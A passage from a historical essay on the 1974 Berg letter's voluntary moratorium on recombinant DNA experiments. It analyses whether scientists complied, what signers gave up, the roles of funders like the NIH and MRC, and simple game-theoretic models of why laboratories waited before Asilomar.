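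Gossip could also reveal a violation. "There were no secrets at Stanford," Cohen said, explaining how Berg had found out about his rival letter. The controversy itself had started because Mertz told a summer class what she was planning. Experiments also involve students, technicians and visitors, who talk and later move to other laboratories. But gossip had failed badly only a year before. Berg didn't find out about the frog experiment until it was finished, although his own student had done it with a colleague at the same university, so he could easily have missed a virus experiment in Birmingham or Basel.

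Some breaches would have left almost no trace. The signers had asked people not even to make Type 2 molecules, so a postdoctoral researcher who joined two viral DNAs in a tube and put the result in the freezer would have broken the pause, as would one whose experiment failed. Neither would have had anything to publish or much reason to mention it. Others may have broken the pause without realizing it, such as a bacteriologist who moved a resistance gene into a new strain and wrongly assumed that some natural strain of that species already carried it. According to Grace, Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. That tendency would have made borderline cases easy to excuse and hard to recognize as breaches.

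The best reason to think that no serious breach stayed hidden in the United States is that scientists, politicians and activists spent about the next five years fighting over recombinant DNA in Congress, in the courts and in town meetings. The activist group Science for the People sued the NIH. Proof that a well-known laboratory had cheated during the pause would have given opponents a powerful argument against letting scientists regulate themselves. Watson, who had signed the letter but soon turned against the whole affair, also had little reason to protect its reputation. Breaches could also come to light. Yi mentions a violation of the later rules at the University of California, San Francisco, during the race to clone the insulin gene.

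How much the silence should count depends on how likely a breach was to be noticed. Suppose someone begins by thinking there was a 30 percent chance that at least one laboratory broke the pause. If a breach had an 80 percent chance of becoming known, then the fact that none did lowers the chance that one happened to

0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8 percent.

If a breach had only a 20 percent chance of becoming known, the same silence lowers it only to

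0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 26 percent.

The starting figure is arbitrary, but the difference between the two cases isn't. An American university laboratory that successfully cloned a tumor-virus gene is probably closer to the 80 percent case, while a tube in a freezer is closer to the 20 percent case or below it.

The evidence is also much thinner outside the United States and Britain. The French work on lambda shows that a laboratory there went on with permitted experiments, but does not show whether it avoided forbidden ones. Japan had biologists who knew plasmids well, since the Honolulu meeting where Cohen and Boyer planned their experiment was a joint American and Japanese conference. Berg and Singer do not mention what Japanese biologists did in 1974. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt 2025) describes a West German debate about the new biology that went back to the 1960s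 and centered on eugenics, cloning and the remaking of human beings. A public focused on those issues was not well placed to notice a forbidden plasmid experiment, and only one German journalist attended Asilomar.

The lack of reported violations is almost no evidence that the Soviet Union honored the pause. Berg told Grace that people in the 1970s often suspected the Russians of using gene splicing to make weapons, and thought the Americans might be doing it too. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that its scientists had used recombinant DNA to engineer bioweapons. Grace's account does not date that work to 1974 or early 1975, so it is not evidence of a breach, but it shows that a state could hide such experiments for years. Military scientists working in secret did not need to publish to advance their careers, and their colleagues could not gossip freely about them.

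Nobody could have known that the pause was "universally observed" in every laboratory in the world. The claim is much more plausible for the academic laboratories in America and Britain whose members wrote to each other, shared materials and met at the same conferences. No breach by any of them is known, and a successful one would have been hard to keep quiet for long.

### What would have happened without the letter?

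Scientists could have obeyed the letter perfectly without it making any difference. Cohen came close to arguing this in August 1974, when he said that scientists' informal restraint over the previous year had been enough to prevent hazardous experiments. He had already made recipients of pSC101 agree to limits similar to those in the letter. Berg's SV40 project, the best-known Type 2 experiment, had been on hold for more than two years before anyone asked for a general pause.

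But Cohen was trying to keep outside regulators away, and his own memorandum contains evidence against him. To stress how voluntary the earlier restraint had been, he contrasted it with the "very substantial peer group pressures" that followed the letter's publication. So less than six weeks after the press conference, Cohen, who had signed the letter, believed it had already changed what colleagues expected of each other. He also knew of a few people whom informal restraint might not have held back.

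Informal restraint was also about to weaken. In the first half of 1974 it depended largely on Cohen, because anyone who wanted to clone DNA in a plasmid had to go to him and accept his terms. The lambda papers of October 1974 began to change that. Without the letter, a virologist who disliked Cohen's terms could have avoided them within about three months of when the pause actually began. Anyone who held back alone also took the same risk as Berg's group, that a neighbor would do the related work first and take the credit. That risk seemed smaller to a biologist who thought rivals had stopped too.

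The organizers did not assume that scientists would respect the pause. According to Grace, this was unclear beforehand, and some scientists had important experiments on hold because of it. Curtiss is the clearest case of the letter influencing someone outside the group. He agreed to the pause and apparently put off an experiment. The herpes group may be another case, though it is uncertain whether it stopped because of the letter, a private word from a colleague or a technical problem.

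If the signers had not published their letter, a handful of laboratories would probably have started Type 1 or Type 2 experiments between July 1974 and February 1975, and some of those experiments would have failed. Berg and Singer recalled that the new methods were harder to put to practical use than people expected. On this estimate, the letter postponed perhaps three to ten experiments by up to seven months. That effect is modest but close to what the seven biologists at MIT had wanted in April.

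## Did it matter that the signers did the experiments themselves?

Cohen and Boyer had tried to publish a warning of their own before they signed Berg's. They ended their frog-DNA manuscript by advising readers to consider carefully the potential hazards of experiments like theirs. In February 1974 an anonymous referee called this paragraph "ridiculous" and remarked that whatever the authors had in mind "hasn't stopped them from doing these experiments". Cohen thought that was a fair point, and he and Boyer cut the warning. He learned years later that the referee was Donald Brown, the biologist who had supplied the frog DNA.

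Brown was in effect accusing them of talking without giving anything up. Five months later the same two men signed a letter asking people to stop, and this letter apparently delayed several experiments. Berg expected the cloning specialists' names to make the letter more persuasive, but he gave no example of a biologist who stopped because of those names. The signers were also eminent. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, wrote that the list "reads like a Who's Who in molecular biology", and some readers may have deferred to the signers because they were famous, without caring whether they did the experiments themselves.

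Practitioners, the people who do or directly control the work, could have won compliance in ways unavailable to people who were merely famous. They could give up their own experiments or refuse materials to anyone who would not wait. They were also likely to know which experiments a pause should cover, and if they stopped, their rivals had less reason to hurry.

### What each signer gave up

A signature is good evidence that a biologist took the hazard seriously only if the postponed experiments were worth more to them than the credit for signing. If the experiments were worth almost nothing to them, a little credit would have been enough reason to sign, even if they thought the hazard was nonsense.

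Signers could gain some credit by joining. Berg guessed that Cohen, Boyer, Davis and Hogness had joined perhaps because they found the request reasonable, or perhaps because they "wanted to have their name associated with something that would have that flavor". He added that Cohen and Hogness later thought the whole thing was stupid.

These four also gave up the least. Hogness kept cloning fruit-fly genes and Davis kept developing lambda. Cohen's laboratory moved on to mouse and sea urchin DNA and published both projects in 1975. The letter only asked people to think carefully about such work. None of the known candidates for forbidden experiments came from Boyer, Davis or Hogness.

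Type 1 did involve Cohen's own subject, the spread of antibiotic resistance, but he had already limited his own experiments in that area. When he and his colleague Annie Chang moved a gene from *Staphylococcus* into *E. coli* in 1973, Cohen deliberately chose a gene for penicillin resistance because *E. coli* strains with that resistance already existed. This is good evidence that he was sincere in his concern about new resistance combinations. It also means that signing a year later ruled out almost nothing he still wanted to do.

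Of the seven who met at MIT, Berg gave up the most. Type 2 ruled out making any more of the SV40 hybrid that Jackson had built and that Berg's project depended on. Berg had already been holding off for more than two years, so the letter only prolonged his sacrifice. But according to Grace, his decision was well known, so it could still work as a signal to others.

Nathans had been cutting up the SV40 genome with restriction enzymes. The letter did not restrict that work, but copying the pieces in a plasmid, a natural next step, was a Type 2 experiment. Baltimore and Weissman, who also knew tumor viruses, lost the same option. The letter affected Watson mainly through his institution, Cold Spring Harbor, which was expanding its work on SV40. Zinder, who studied bacteria and the viruses that infect them, and Roblin, who had been writing about gene therapy, had no obvious experiments to lose.

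None of the eleven signers is known to have stopped an experiment in progress in July 1974. The clearest sacrifices came from two people who did not sign. Mertz remembered thinking in 1971 that she had a really good thesis project and "these guys are telling me I can't do my project". She decided that even if the chance of disaster was one in 10^30, she did not want to be responsible for it. Curtiss, in an August 1974 letter to the signers that Fredrickson quotes, promised to stop the Type 1 experiments "that I was currently engaged in" and not to start any of Type 2.

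So the letter was a weaker signal than you would expect from a list of eleven practitioners. It was credible as a sacrifice mostly because of Berg, who had made his sacrifice in 1971. The four cloning specialists did give up an option. They had the plasmid, the enzyme and the skill, and could probably have tried to clone SV40 DNA within weeks. That option was worth something even to a biologist with no immediate plan to use it, but less than a project already under way.

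### Cohen's plasmid and Lewis's viruses

Before the letter, Cohen could restrict other laboratories more directly, because he decided who got pSC101. In *Self-Regulation re: Molecular Cloning Experiments*, the memorandum of August 1974, he wrote that recipients had to agree not to use the plasmid to put DNA from any tumor virus, or from any virus that causes human disease, into bacteria. They also had to agree not to create combinations of antibiotic resistance unknown in nature, and not to pass the plasmid on to anyone outside their own laboratory.

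The ban on sharing the plasmid protected the other two conditions. A plasmid copies itself inside bacteria, so a single recipient could have grown enough to supply every laboratory in Europe without asking any of them to accept those conditions.

The memorandum correctly calls these terms "somewhat less stringent" than the letter's. Oddly, they did not mention toxins, which the letter covered, so a recipient of pSC101 could have used it to put the tetanus toxin gene into *E. coli* without breaking any of Cohen's conditions. The terms also left out animal viruses that caused neither tumors nor human disease, and hybrids made without the plasmid, both of which the letter covered.

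Cohen admitted in the memorandum that he could not enforce these terms. In 1995 he added that he had never asked for a signature. He had sent a covering letter that stated the conditions, relied on mutual respect, and would not have sued anyone who broke them. His 1995 account mentions the conditions on resistance and on passing the plasmid along, but not the one on viruses. The memorandum is probably the better guide, because he wrote it within months of the shipments. He could have refused to deal with an offender again, but the plasmid copied itself, so anyone who already had it had little reason to come back to him.

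Even before Cohen began sending pSC101 to other universities, he had trouble keeping control of it at Stanford. A few days after the frog experiment succeeded in 1973, Hogness asked for the plasmid to clone fruit-fly genes. Cohen was inclined to say yes, since Hogness had once let him work in his laboratory, but Boyer asked if he was crazy. Cohen then told Hogness he could have it the day the first cloning paper came out. According to Cohen, Morrow later told him that Hogness had taken some of the plasmid DNA from Morrow's refrigerator, then realized he should not have. Berg, the chairman of Hogness's department, was furious, mainly with Cohen for refusing. Cohen, who did not have tenure, gave in and handed over the plasmid several weeks before the paper appeared.

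This is Cohen's account, though he also says Hogness told him he regretted what he had done. Cohen was protecting his scientific priority rather than the public. But if he could not hold out for a few months against senior colleagues at his own medical school, he would have had trouble doing so for the sake of safety. Within a year, all three men had signed a letter that relied on voluntary restraint.

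Andrew Lewis had tried to restrict access to his hybrids of SV40 and adenovirus for safety reasons. Adenovirus infects practically everyone, so he worried that an escaped hybrid might carry SV40 genes from person to person. Other virologists wanted the hybrids because they could multiply without help, which made them a good tool for studying how SV40 causes tumors. Like Cohen two years later, Lewis wanted to attach conditions to sharing something his colleagues needed.

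Grace reports, from Krimsky's history, that in August 1971 Watson threatened to write to the director of the NIH about a conspiracy to keep valuable viruses from other scientists, to tell the readers of *Science* what kind of person Lewis was, and to complain to Congress that public money was paying for materials the public's scientists could not get. Lewis sent the samples before he had the written undertakings he wanted. Fredrickson notes that not all of Lewis's friends and co-workers at the NIH shared his fears.

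By June 1974 the undertakings existed, but Lewis complained to Berg that several members of Berg's committee had not yet supported the scheme because they disliked restrictions on scientific inquiry. He did not say that any of them had broken a signed agreement. These members were among those about to ask scientists everywhere for voluntary restraint, but they had not supported a modest version of it when a less prominent colleague asked.

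Lewis's case also weakens the argument that doing the work is enough to win compliance. He handled the hybrids himself, had the samples, and was prepared to slow his colleagues down, but he was young and almost unknown. Controlling the samples seems to have restrained people who already more or less agreed with the conditions, but it did much less to restrain someone senior who did not.

### A line that colleagues could accept

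The signers' technical knowledge probably mattered more than their control over materials. Without Cohen's knowledge of plasmids, the committee might have published its much broader first proposal.

The broad halt to plasmid work that Lewis wanted would have been easier to apply than Type 1, so it is doubtful that practitioners drew a clearer line than outsiders would have.

 

To follow Type 1, a biologist had to know which resistance genes a strain already had and which combinations already existed in nature. The specialists set limits that their colleagues could accept. Cohen's exemptions let biologists keep using the everyday tools of cloning, so they could obey the letter without closing their laboratories.

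In an interview that Grace quotes, Baltimore said the committee had thought about this "strategically". He said the two types of experiment were obvious enough for people to accept without much thought, while the arguments about other experiments were more convoluted and relied on vaguer information. Curtiss's pledge fits this account. He sorted his own experiments by the letter's two types and knew which ones to stop, even though he thought the list was too short.

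Because the line between banned and permitted experiments depended on technical exemptions, a small error in wording could also change what seemed to be banned. The version that *Nature* printed was missing a word from the Type 1 recommendation, and Ephraim Anderson, the London expert on gut bacteria, could read it as a ban on research he had been doing for years. The error helped to antagonize Anderson, whose support would have been useful in Britain. According to Fredrickson, he immediately sent the journal a note wishing that the Academy's statement "had been presented less pompously". Ken Murray, who was developing lambda in Edinburgh, published a more conciliatory note beside it.

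### The fear of losing a race

Cohen's quarrel with Hogness also shows how closely these biologists watched each other. Cohen told Hogness that if they published at about the same time, people would see the cloning of animal genes "largely as your discovery", because Hogness was internationally known and Cohen was not. Cohen thought Hogness was probably able to publish his fruit-fly work before the end of 1974 because he got the plasmid a few weeks early. Biologists who cared about a lead of a few weeks were unlikely to pause their own experiments for seven months while their strongest competitors went ahead.

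Suppose ten other laboratories could do a particular tumor-virus experiment, and each has a 20 percent chance of doing it during the pause. A biologist who waits then has a 0.8^10 ≈ 11 percent chance that nobody else does it first. If the four strongest laboratories publicly drop out and keep their word, the chance rises to 0.8^6 ≈ 26 percent. If the other six then feel less hurried because they expect less competition, and each has only a 5 percent chance of going ahead, it rises to 0.95^6 ≈ 74 percent. These figures are invented, but most of the increase comes from the change in the other laboratories' expectations, so the leaders' signatures could matter even if the leaders had no such experiment planned.

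This seems the most convincing reason for wanting practitioners' names, and it explains why Berg was glad to have the four cloning specialists even though they gave up so little by signing. But the evidence for it is indirect. No biologist is on record saying that he waited because Cohen or Boyer was waiting. The reassurance was also incomplete, since the developers of lambda in Britain and France had not signed. And a virologist who put off an SV40 experiment could see that the Stanford laboratories were still improving their methods on frog and fly DNA, and might well start on viruses with better tools as soon as the pause ended.

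### Whose experiments looked dangerous?

The people who first raised the alarm mostly had little of their own work at stake. Pollack had been exposed to the new techniques at Cold Spring Harbor but didn't need to use them, so he "could afford to be worried about it". In an interview that Grace quotes, he said he would probably have found a rationalization if he had been using them, because "a shade comes over your eyes when the problems affect your own work".

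Berg and Watson, who both signed the letter, saw the same thing. Berg complained that everybody wanted to "draw a circle around their work" and call it pure and the next person's work nasty. Singer thought younger scientists were more willing to raise broad social questions, unless they were doing the research under discussion.

Grace considers a more innocent explanation, that people know more about their own experiments and that all the experiments were in fact safe. But in that case, well-informed colleagues should have been able to settle most of their disagreement by talking. She also notes that leading scientists became much more worried once less skilled people could join DNA, which might reflect the same bias or good judgment. Berg said that a biochemist who spilled an important experiment would suck it back up into a pipette without thinking, even if it was dangerous.

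Watson's record doesn't suggest a consistent view of risk. After the first Asilomar meeting he was so worried about cat leukemia virus that he banned it, and cats, from Cold Spring Harbor, yet he was pushing the laboratory further into work on SV40. He strongly supported the 1974 letter and then turned against it. Berg suspected that Watson had worked out the cost of building the secure facilities the new safety rules required. Berg had already paid for such a laboratory at Stanford, so the rules were cheaper for him than for Cold Spring Harbor. He did not draw the parallel, but each man's opinion of the rules matched his own laboratory's costs.

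The same suspicion applies to the letter. The signers exempted from the moratorium the frog and fruit-fly experiments that four of them were doing or had recently done. Roblin defended the distinction by arguing that caution should depend on what biologists knew. They had some idea how a tumor virus might behave in a bacterium, but no particular reason to expect trouble from an unknown piece of animal DNA. Lewis could have answered that ignorance was a reason to wait. His proposal to leave the decision to people with no stake in the research would have addressed the bias, but those people could not have reassured rival scientists by giving up experiments of their own.

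The best defense of the narrow list is that colleagues might have ignored a longer one. Cohen and Boyer were ready to object in print to the first draft, and Baltimore thought the committee would have had "much more difficulty getting the statement accepted" if it had taken a strong line on the other experiments. Lewis's broader halt did not happen, but he made his case privately and without the Academy behind him, so his failure is weak evidence that a longer list would have been ignored.

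Whether the trade was good depends on where the danger lay. Suppose laboratories had planned ten experiments of Types 1 and 2 and fifty more with animal DNA. A narrow request covering only the first ten would stop nine experiments if 90 percent of laboratories complied. A broad request covering all sixty would stop twenty-four if only 40 percent complied, but just four of those would be among the ten that the committee feared most. If nearly all the risk was in those ten, the narrow request was better. If a random piece of animal DNA was about as likely to cause harm as a piece of SV40, the broad request was better. In that case, the laboratories that most needed to stop included those of Cohen, Davis and Hogness.

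## Did it matter that the field was small and depended on a few funders?

The signers could promise to keep their own laboratories out of a race, but a worried virologist also had to consider the other laboratories that might join one. In 1974 there were perhaps a few dozen of those worldwide. Grace reports that Martin Rees, a British astronomer who has written about catastrophic risks from technology, suspects the field's small size made a voluntary agreement easier to reach. He thinks one would be harder to reach now, partly because scientists compete more intensely and partly because of commercial pressure. His view is reasonable, but it is only a hunch from someone outside the field.

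A less flattering explanation is that the biologists did what their funders wanted. Most of them depended on a few public bodies for funding, chiefly the NIH in the United States and the Medical Research Council (MRC) in Britain. If those bodies had ordered everyone to stop, the number of laboratories would hardly have mattered, because a funder can send the same letter to fifty laboratories or five hundred.

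### How small was the field?

Attendance at meetings gives a rough idea of the field's size. In September 1972 about fifty molecular biologists from twelve countries, nearly twenty of them from the United States, met near Basel for a workshop on the enzymes that cut DNA. They spent one evening on the possible hazards of joining DNA. The Gordon Conference of 1973 drew about 140 people and Asilomar in 1975 about 150, some ninety of them American. Fredrickson writes that the rest came from twelve countries, but the participant list he prints includes people from fifteen, among them Poland, Israel and the Soviet Union.

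These figures overstate the number of laboratories. Eight of the people at Asilomar came from Stanford and five from the Pasteur Institute in Paris, and others were NIH officials or lawyers, of whom there were four. Britain had about half a dozen highly productive laboratories in all of molecular biology, and most of their work was unrelated to gene splicing.

Because the field was small, two talks could reach many of the people who mattered. In late May 1974, Nathans told a workshop in Ghent, Belgium, about the coming recommendations and found general agreement (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*). The audience for Baltimore's reading at Cold Spring Harbor soon afterwards included Charles Weissmann of Zürich and Lennart Philipson of Sweden, who both hoped to use the new methods. They and ten colleagues from Western Europe and Israel wrote to the European Molecular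 Biology Organization (EMBO) to ask for safety advice and special laboratories for risky work.

By 8 July, Weissmann was complaining that scientists still had no way to do experiments of great interest. The press conference was ten days away, and neither the NIH nor the MRC had yet written to its scientists about a pause. So at least one leading European scientist already seems to have regarded the experiments as off limits until somebody built a safe place to do them.

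### Waiting if the others wait

In what game theorists call an assurance game, each player prefers to cooperate if the others do, but the worst outcome is to be the only one who cooperates. For example, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. Both would rather have the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the other will turn up does better to go after the hare.

Suppose a virologist in 1974 scored the outcomes like this. Waiting while everybody else waits is worth 3, because nobody takes the risk or gains a lead. Going ahead is worth 2, whatever the others do. Waiting while somebody else goes ahead is worth 0. If p is the chance that all the others wait, then waiting is worth 3p on average, so the virologist should wait if p is above two-thirds.

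With ten other laboratories, p is above two-thirds if each is a little over 96 percent likely to wait. That figure rises to about 99.2 percent with 49 others and about 99.992 percent with 4,999. A biologist might be that sure about someone whose students she had hired, but she wouldn't be that sure about each of five thousand strangers.

The chance of perfect compliance shrinks in the same way. If each of 50 laboratories independently complies with probability 0.99, the chance that they all comply is

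0.99^50 ≈ 0.61.

With 5,000 laboratories it is

0.99^5000 ≈ 1.5 × 10^-22,

which is practically zero.

Real laboratories read the same journals and watched each other, so their decisions were not independent. Suppose there was a 90 percent chance that the field would cooperate, with each laboratory complying with probability 0.999, and a 10 percent chance that it wouldn't, with each complying with probability 0.909. The average probability of compliance is still 0.99, but the chance that all 50 laboratories comply rises from 61 percent to about 86 percent. For 5,000 laboratories it rises only to about 0.6 percent, so solidarity helps a small field much more than a large one.

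One breach also need not end a pause. If 50 laboratories each have a 99 percent chance of complying, there is almost a 99 percent chance of no more than two breaches, and other scientists might have kept to the pause despite two, especially if they never heard of them. In a field of 5,000 laboratories there would be about fifty breaches, but the pause would still have postponed 99 percent of the experiments. Whether that is good enough depends on the danger, and fifty breaches are far too many if people fear an epidemic that could start from a single flask.

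The scores are more doubtful than the arithmetic. For an ambitious biologist who thought the hazard was imaginary, going ahead while everybody else waited might have been worth 4. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and hearing that his rivals had stopped would only make him hurry. For him to wait, that 4 had to fall below 3, the score for waiting along with everyone else. Real worry about the hazard could lower the score, and so could the prospect of angry colleagues, which is worse in a field where the same hundred people meet every summer.

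The letter's final wording suited an assurance game better than the early drafts did. Fredrickson, who compared the drafts, thinks the Academy's reviewers helped to shift the emphasis from the signers' apparent self-sacrifice to a call for all scientists to join them. A biologist might admire eleven colleagues for making a sacrifice and still carry on with his own experiments, but a call for everyone to stop gives him some reason to think that others will.

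Biologists in this small field did not always trust each other. Weissmann told an interviewer in May 1975 that someone had accused the Americans of setting up a "closed shop". This person said the Americans had got the first interesting results and would probably go on exploring them, while spreading a moratorium that kept others from taking up the technique. Weissmann did not say whether he agreed. The charge had some basis, since several signers did go on cloning.

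The sharing of tumor viruses had already gone badly. An NIH committee set up in 1972 approved the signed agreements that Andrew Lewis wanted for his hybrid viruses. According to Fredrickson, "a number of the researchers failed to live up to the agreement", even though the field was just as small, the promises were in writing, and the main American funder backed them. These agreements were private, though, so breaking one let down Lewis and the NIH but didn't give rivals elsewhere a reason to hurry.

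### What the funders did

When the Academy released the letter in July, NIH director Robert Stone wrote to the Academy's president, Philip Handler, that the issue was urgent. But the NIH was so slow to set up the advisory committee that Berg complained to Stone on 10 December. Berg thought many researchers would take the delay as a sign that the NIH did not care about the hazards. He feared it would be hard to persuade them to keep waiting if there was nothing to show by February. He would probably not have worried about persuading them if the NIH had been forcing them to wait.

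Ronald Lamont-Havers, the acting director, replied on 19 December that the National Institutes of Health had endorsed the moratorium and "initiated steps" to see that its own scientists and contractors "abide by the recommendations". Grantees would be "cautioned similarly". The difference in wording matters because university biologists mostly worked on grants. Lamont-Havers mentioned no penalty and did not say when these steps had begun. By the date of his reply, 154 of the pause's 224 days had passed.

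He explained that the NIH could move as fast as the MRC only if it skipped its usual attempt to win the agreement of scientists outside the government. An agency that wanted its grantees' agreement before it set up a committee was unlikely to cut off their money for ignoring a voluntary request.

The MRC was quicker and blunter. Within about a week of the letter's publication, it sent recommendations to all its British laboratories. In *My predictions of synthesising at the Ashby commission*, a recorded reminiscence, Brenner recalls a letter from the MRC's secretary in August or September 1974 "enjoining" him not to do any of the experiments. Brenner was on the council's scientific staff, so this was an instruction from his employer. He found it "very easy to obey" and joked about the difference between chastity and impotence, apparently meaning that he could not have done the experiments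 anyway.

On 27 July, the day after *Science* printed the letter, Britain also got a working party to assess the new methods. Fredrickson credits the MRC with setting it up, but a minister's answer in Parliament named the Advisory Board for the Research Councils (Hansard, 1975). Lord Ashby, a former vice-chancellor of Cambridge, chaired the working party. On 5 November he told Berg that its members agreed the pause "has been valuable in prompting workers in this field to assess the situation", but he did not say that it should continue (Ashby, 1974). The members thought the danger could be reduced by the ordinary containment that laboratories used for dangerous germs, or by "disarming the bug" with mutations that would stop it surviving in people.

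Two weeks later Brenner (1974) gave Berg the unofficial news that the working party would allow all the experiments under normal bacteriological containment. He also reported that British officials did not know whether the Asilomar meeting was official or private, so British and American funders were not running the pause together.

The working party published its report in January 1975. In *Tailored genes*, a column in The Spectator, Dixon (1975) thought it extraordinary that the members confirmed the hazards and suggested safeguards, yet did not support even a temporary halt while scientists developed the safeguards.

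For the last month or so of the pause, a British biologist could have cited an official report to argue that adequate methods already existed. On one reading of the Berg letter, that was enough to justify starting. No account names a laboratory that started. This is weak evidence that biologists did not need official backing to keep waiting, because Asilomar was only weeks away, the MRC may not have withdrawn its instruction, and Ashby had described the report to Berg as a paper for discussion rather than a final policy.

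France came closest to real enforcement. In the summer of 1974 the government's research agency, the Délégation Générale à la Recherche Scientifique et Technique, used its reviews of research grants to impose a moratorium like the American one. Fredrickson mentions this only in a footnote, which relies on a magazine article and on Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute. If reviewers could reject an application because it proposed a forbidden experiment, French biologists did face some penalty. But Fredrickson gives no example of a refusal, and the reviews could affect only projects that needed new money.

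EMBO had almost nothing it could withdraw from scientists who ignored the pause. It was a private association of scientists, founded in 1964, that paid for fellowships, courses and workshops but did not run its members' laboratories. John Kendrew, its secretary general, wrote to Berg on 19 July to support the planned conference. In December the governments that financed EMBO's work set aside about $6,000 to help people attend. Thirty-five Europeans went, more than half of them EMBO members. EMBO probably did more for the pause by bringing people together, since Nathans had given his early warning at an EMBO workshop in Ghent. It did not set up its standing committee on recombinant DNA until January 1976.

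None of these bodies is on record as threatening to punish anyone before the pause ended, apart from whatever French reviewers may have told applicants. Grace writes that the pause was "not enforced", unlike the later safety rules, which biologists had to follow if they wanted NIH money. That seems right, with France as a partial exception.

A funder can also influence people without making threats. A biologist whose grant was due for renewal might well have taken a caution from the NIH seriously. But the NIH gave out most of its money on the advice of other scientists, so someone who broke the pause might have found that the reviewers of his next application had kept it. Nobody is on record as having worried about this, but it is hard to separate the influence of funders from that of colleagues, because in a small field they were partly the same people.

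### Publicity and the fear of new laws

The letter appeared in three journals, so every biologist in the field could assume that the others had seen it, and nobody could easily claim ignorance. This probably explains much of the "peer group pressures" that Cohen noticed within six weeks. Newspapers and television spread the request further, sometimes inaccurately. The BBC, for example, called it a "world ban" on certain genetic experiments.

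The press sometimes paid little attention. Dixon complained that the Ashby report got only muted coverage in two newspapers, a few seconds on the television news and one sensational headline about a "super-bug". People in Britain were too worried about the economy to care. British biologists were therefore under little public pressure in the last weeks of the pause, when they also had the best official excuse to break it.

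Molecular biologists in America had more reason to fear control by outsiders. Since 1966, institutions with NIH money had needed a local review board to approve their experiments on patients. In the early 1970s the government went further and barred federal money for studies of drugs that cause abortion, and in 1974 it did the same for all research on fetuses. Molecular biologists could easily imagine that gene splicing would be restricted next.

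In *Self-Regulation re*, the August 1974 memorandum, Cohen worried that press accounts of the letter might lead people to impose stringent restrictions "from without". Lederberg shared that fear. According to EMBO's account of its own history, John Tooze, its former executive director, feared that unwarranted alarm would bring rules that made the research all but impossible.

This fear gave biologists a reason to want everyone else to obey the letter. It gave them less reason to obey it themselves, since a hidden experiment would not provoke Congress. A virologist who heard that a rival was cloning herpes DNA might otherwise have ignored it or hurried to catch up. If he thought a scandal could shut down his own research, he was more likely to call the rival and complain.

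The threat of lawsuits came too late to have the same effect. Grace reports that a talk on legal liability by Roger Dworkin, a law professor, frightened many of the scientists at Asilomar into agreeing on recommendations. Dworkin spoke on the evening of 26 February, and the pause ended the next day. His talk may help explain how the pause ended, but not why scientists had kept it for seven months.

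### Few companies and few soldiers

Most known researchers in the field were academics who wanted credit from their colleagues, and their colleagues could withhold it. Hardly anyone worked for an employer with other priorities. Of the roughly 150 scientists at Asilomar, six came from companies (two from Roche and one each from Merck, General Electric, Searle and the Italian firm Lepetit), one from the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, and one from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. The attendees are not a fair sample of the field, because Berg chose the guests and a secret weapons program would not have sent anyone.

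### People or paymasters?

Judging by the timing, the small number of laboratories probably explains more than the small number of funders. Biologists in Ghent agreed to the idea in May, Weissmann was frustrated by the delay in early July, and Curtiss promised to stop on 6 August, only nineteen days after the press conference. The MRC's instruction may have reached British laboratories before then, but Curtiss was in Alabama, where the NIH had at most cautioned people. Cohen's control over pSC101 doesn't explain much either, since no rush of forbidden experiments is known to have followed once researchers could use lambda instead.

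The broken agreements over Lewis's viruses suggest that a small field was not enough to keep scientists to an agreement without publicity. It also helped that few of these laboratories had a forbidden experiment ready to go. If hundreds had, some would surely have gone ahead, and the others would have had good reason to follow. Only funders like the NIH and the MRC could then have maintained the pause, by refusing to pay for the work, a power they had in 1974 but scarcely used.

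## Did it matter that the pause was short?

The funders hardly used their power, so the pause depended on most biologists thinking it better to wait than to go ahead, and they could have changed their minds as the months passed. A virologist who put off an SV40 experiment in July 1974 waited about seven months, and few would have agreed to wait seven years.

Cook-Deegan makes a similar point in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a federal bioethics commission, by comparing scientists to racing drivers. They could hold their positions for "a few laps under the caution flag", which tells drivers to slow down after a crash. They would have been much less willing to accept a permanent governor, a device that limits an engine's speed.

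### When is it worth waiting?

A laboratory has reason to wait as long as

c × T < H,

where c is the cost of each month of delay, T is the number of months it still expects to wait, and H is the harm and blame it expects to avoid by waiting. H includes only harm that the delay would prevent. If an experiment will be just as dangerous after the pause as before it, waiting only postpones the harm.

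Suppose a laboratory loses 1 point for each month of delay, perhaps because its lead over a rival shrinks by a month, and H is 10 points. In July it expects the pause to end in seven months. It would lose 7 points by waiting, which is less than 10, so it waits. By December, two months remain. The laboratory can't get back the five months it has already lost, so it would lose only 2 more points by waiting, and it has less reason to go ahead than it did in July.

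Now suppose nobody has set an end date, and the laboratory thinks there is a 5 percent chance each month that the pause will end. It expects to wait 1 / 0.05 = 20 months. It would lose 20 points by waiting, so it goes ahead. Even if something made it wait until December, it would still expect to wait another 20 months. By then it might expect an even longer wait, if it took the lack of progress as a sign that nobody was in a hurry to end the pause.

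The real pause began between these cases and became more like the first. The signers had tied its end to conditions rather than a date, but from September 1974 biologists could expect a decision in February 1975. For most of them c was also small, because they could continue nearly all their other work.

Even one of the signers, David Baltimore, may have been an exception. According to *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a profile of Berg in the magazine *Distillations*, Baltimore set aside polio studies that used the new technique. The profile does not make clear whether he had already begun them. If he had, he gave up more than the other signers are known to have given up.

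### Four days at Asilomar

The conference opened on Monday 24 February 1975, and the participants had until noon on Thursday to reach a decision. Berg told them that the letter's writers had not anticipated how it would affect other scientists, and that the organizers had no experience with this kind of decision.

The strain showed on Tuesday, when Richard Novick, a plasmid specialist from New York, presented his panel's long plan for sorting experiments by risk. Lederberg feared the plan would turn into legislation. Ephraim Anderson asked which panel members had experience with organisms that could cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they probably had too little. Watson then called for ending the pause without the kind of restrictions the panel wanted. Maxine Singer immediately stood up and asked what had changed in six months to make him abandon a movement he had helped launch.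 Fredrickson, who takes the exchange from a reporter's account, does not record a reply from Watson.

Watson complained at the conference that nobody could measure the risks. This was a serious objection to a long pause. If scientists had to wait until they understood the hazard, but could not study it without doing the experiments, the pause had no limit.

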